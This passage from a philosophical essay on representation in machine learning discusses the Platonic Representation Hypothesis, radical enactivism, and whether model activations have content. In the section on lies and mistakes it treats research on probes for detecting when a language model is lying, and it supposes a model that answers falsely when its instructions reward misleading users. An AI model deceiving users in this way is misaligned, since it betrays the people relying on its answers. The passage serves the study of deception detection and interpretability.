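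Machine learning researchers also use "representation" to mean a model's internal encoding of its data. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this use but think researchers sometimes slide from it into claims about content. Their main example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024). To compare two models, Huh and colleagues measured how similar each model's activations were for every pair of inputs, then checked whether the same pairs were similar in both models. For instance, "river" might be closer to "stream" than to "invoice" in both. They found that these similarities match more closely between larger and better models, even when one handles text and another images, and suggested that such models are all approaching the structure of one underlying reality.

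Landau and Keren reply that agreement between models doesn't determine what either one represents, because it can't settle which of several correlated things a state is about. The frog and the fly example had the same difficulty. Two copies of a road map agree perfectly even if both show a bridge that is no longer there. Landau and Keren also cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues showing that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Much of the agreement disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, though some local agreement remained.

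Landau and Keren recommend asking what an activation does for the rest of the model in a particular task. Like Williams, they follow Shea on how learning can give an activation a function. They discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. If content depends on history, Swampman has no content at first, although Shea allows that he could acquire it by interacting with his surroundings.

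If content depends on history, probes and interventions can't detect it by themselves. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a network identical to a trained one. Every probe would give the same reading on both, and every intervention would have the same effect. Interpretability researchers who want to say what an activation is about therefore have to study how the model came to have it. A radical enactivist would agree with nearly all of this, but would add that the history explains why the activation is useful without making it true or false.

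### Lies, mistakes and false alarms

Research on lying would lose more by giving up content. On the standard view in philosophy, as Williams and colleagues describe it, lying is asserting something you don't believe, and deceiving is intentionally causing a false belief. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The title can be true only if the model has states with content, since a model can't lie about a bridge unless something in it represents the bridge as being a certain way.

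Suppose a model has two states, one that usually accompanies true sentences and one that usually accompanies false ones. When the model answers a question about the capital of Australia, either state can accompany a true or a false answer, which gives four cases.

| Model's answer | The state usually goes with | If the state has content | If it has no content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | true sentences | an honest answer | a true sentence with the usual state |
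| Sydney | false sentences | a lie | a false sentence with the usual state |
| Sydney | true sentences | an honest mistake | a false sentence with an unusual state |
| Canberra | false sentences | a failed lie | a true sentence with an unusual state |

The last column still distinguishes all four cases, but it no longer explains why the second is worse than the third. Radical enactivism also makes a lie detector hard to evaluate. If researchers score the probe against the truth of the answers, it loses points for not flagging honest mistakes, which a lie detector shouldn't flag. To score it against lies, they need to know what the model believes, and on this view the model has no beliefs.

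An enactivist can recover part of the distinction between lying and being mistaken by looking at how the model behaves in different circumstances. Suppose it nearly always answers "Canberra" to a plain question but "Sydney" when its instructions reward misleading the user, and that changing a particular internal state restores the answer "Canberra". Then the false answer depends on the instructions and on an identifiable internal cause, whereas a model that answers "Sydney" regardless of who asks or what its instructions reward just has the capital wrong. Developers could use this difference to decide what to fix. They couldn't say that the model asserts something it internally represents as false, but they could say when it produces a false sentence and what causes it to.

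Williams and colleagues mention a looser definition, on which a model deceives if it keeps giving misleading answers in situations where users predictably misunderstand them. They object that the hope of detecting deception from internal states depends on a richer definition, in which those states matter. This is a fair objection to a definition that covers only outputs, but the enactivist's version also includes internal states, though only as causes.

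Their paper is also the best argument that interpretability would lose something by giving up theories of content, because it is an example of philosophers improving experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing probes for truth generalised badly to new statements. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark responded with better test data and interventions to check that the states they had found affect the model's answers. Jacqueline Harding turned criteria from theories of content into advice on choosing probes and interventions, and argued that one popular way of removing information from activations can't separate the property researchers have in mind from correlated properties.

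A radical enactivist could keep most of this advice. Checking that a system uses a state means checking what the state causes, and separating a property from others that occur with it means finding the right correlation. In research on introspection, philosophers pointed out that a model might describe itself accurately just by knowing about models in general, so Binder and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. This experiment also doesn't assume that the model's states have content. Levinstein and Herrmann's full requirement, however, is that a belief should drive behaviour *appropriate to its content*, and an enactivist has to drop that clause or, like Egan, treat the content as the researchers' gloss. The gloss may still have led the researchers to the right experiment.

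### Could a model's states start to represent?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any physical system first comes to have representations, and argues that no major theory can explain this. For the first case, each theory relies on concepts that only make sense for a system that already represents. Dretske, for example, thought that a state acquires the function of indicating something during a period of learning, but Wu argues that the learner must already have the right organisation for its states to acquire such functions. Wu makes the same objection to teleosemantics, predictive processing and enactivism.

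The charge doesn't obviously fit Hutto and Myin's account of basic minds, which assumes no representations. It better fits their account of speech, which already had trouble explaining how people first came to correct one another against the facts.

Language models interest Wu because they are the first systems to perform so well without clearly having made the transition to representing, though Wu doesn't claim that they haven't made it. The paper separates natural information, the kind tree rings carry, from statistical encoding, which compresses the regularities in data, as a network's activations do. Representation in the demanding sense also requires that a state be directed at something, that the system use it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and that it be able to misrepresent, with the failure registering in the system's own organisation and not only in an observer's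 judgement.

A radical enactivist could use these distinctions to say that a model has information and statistical encodings but no content. But the requirement of sensitivity to content is hard to apply. Every step in a network responds to numbers, whatever the numbers are about. Neurons likewise respond to voltages and chemicals, and Wu doesn't conclude that brains lack representations. So the fact that a model's layers work only on positions in activation space doesn't show that the model lacks them. The requirement about failure is easier to test. A model with a search tool can find that an answer was wrong and replace it, and researchers can trace what changed inside. Hutto and Myin could compare this to the device that tries another key when the first one sticks, although a model that corrects an answer about Australia doesn't test the answer directly against Australia.
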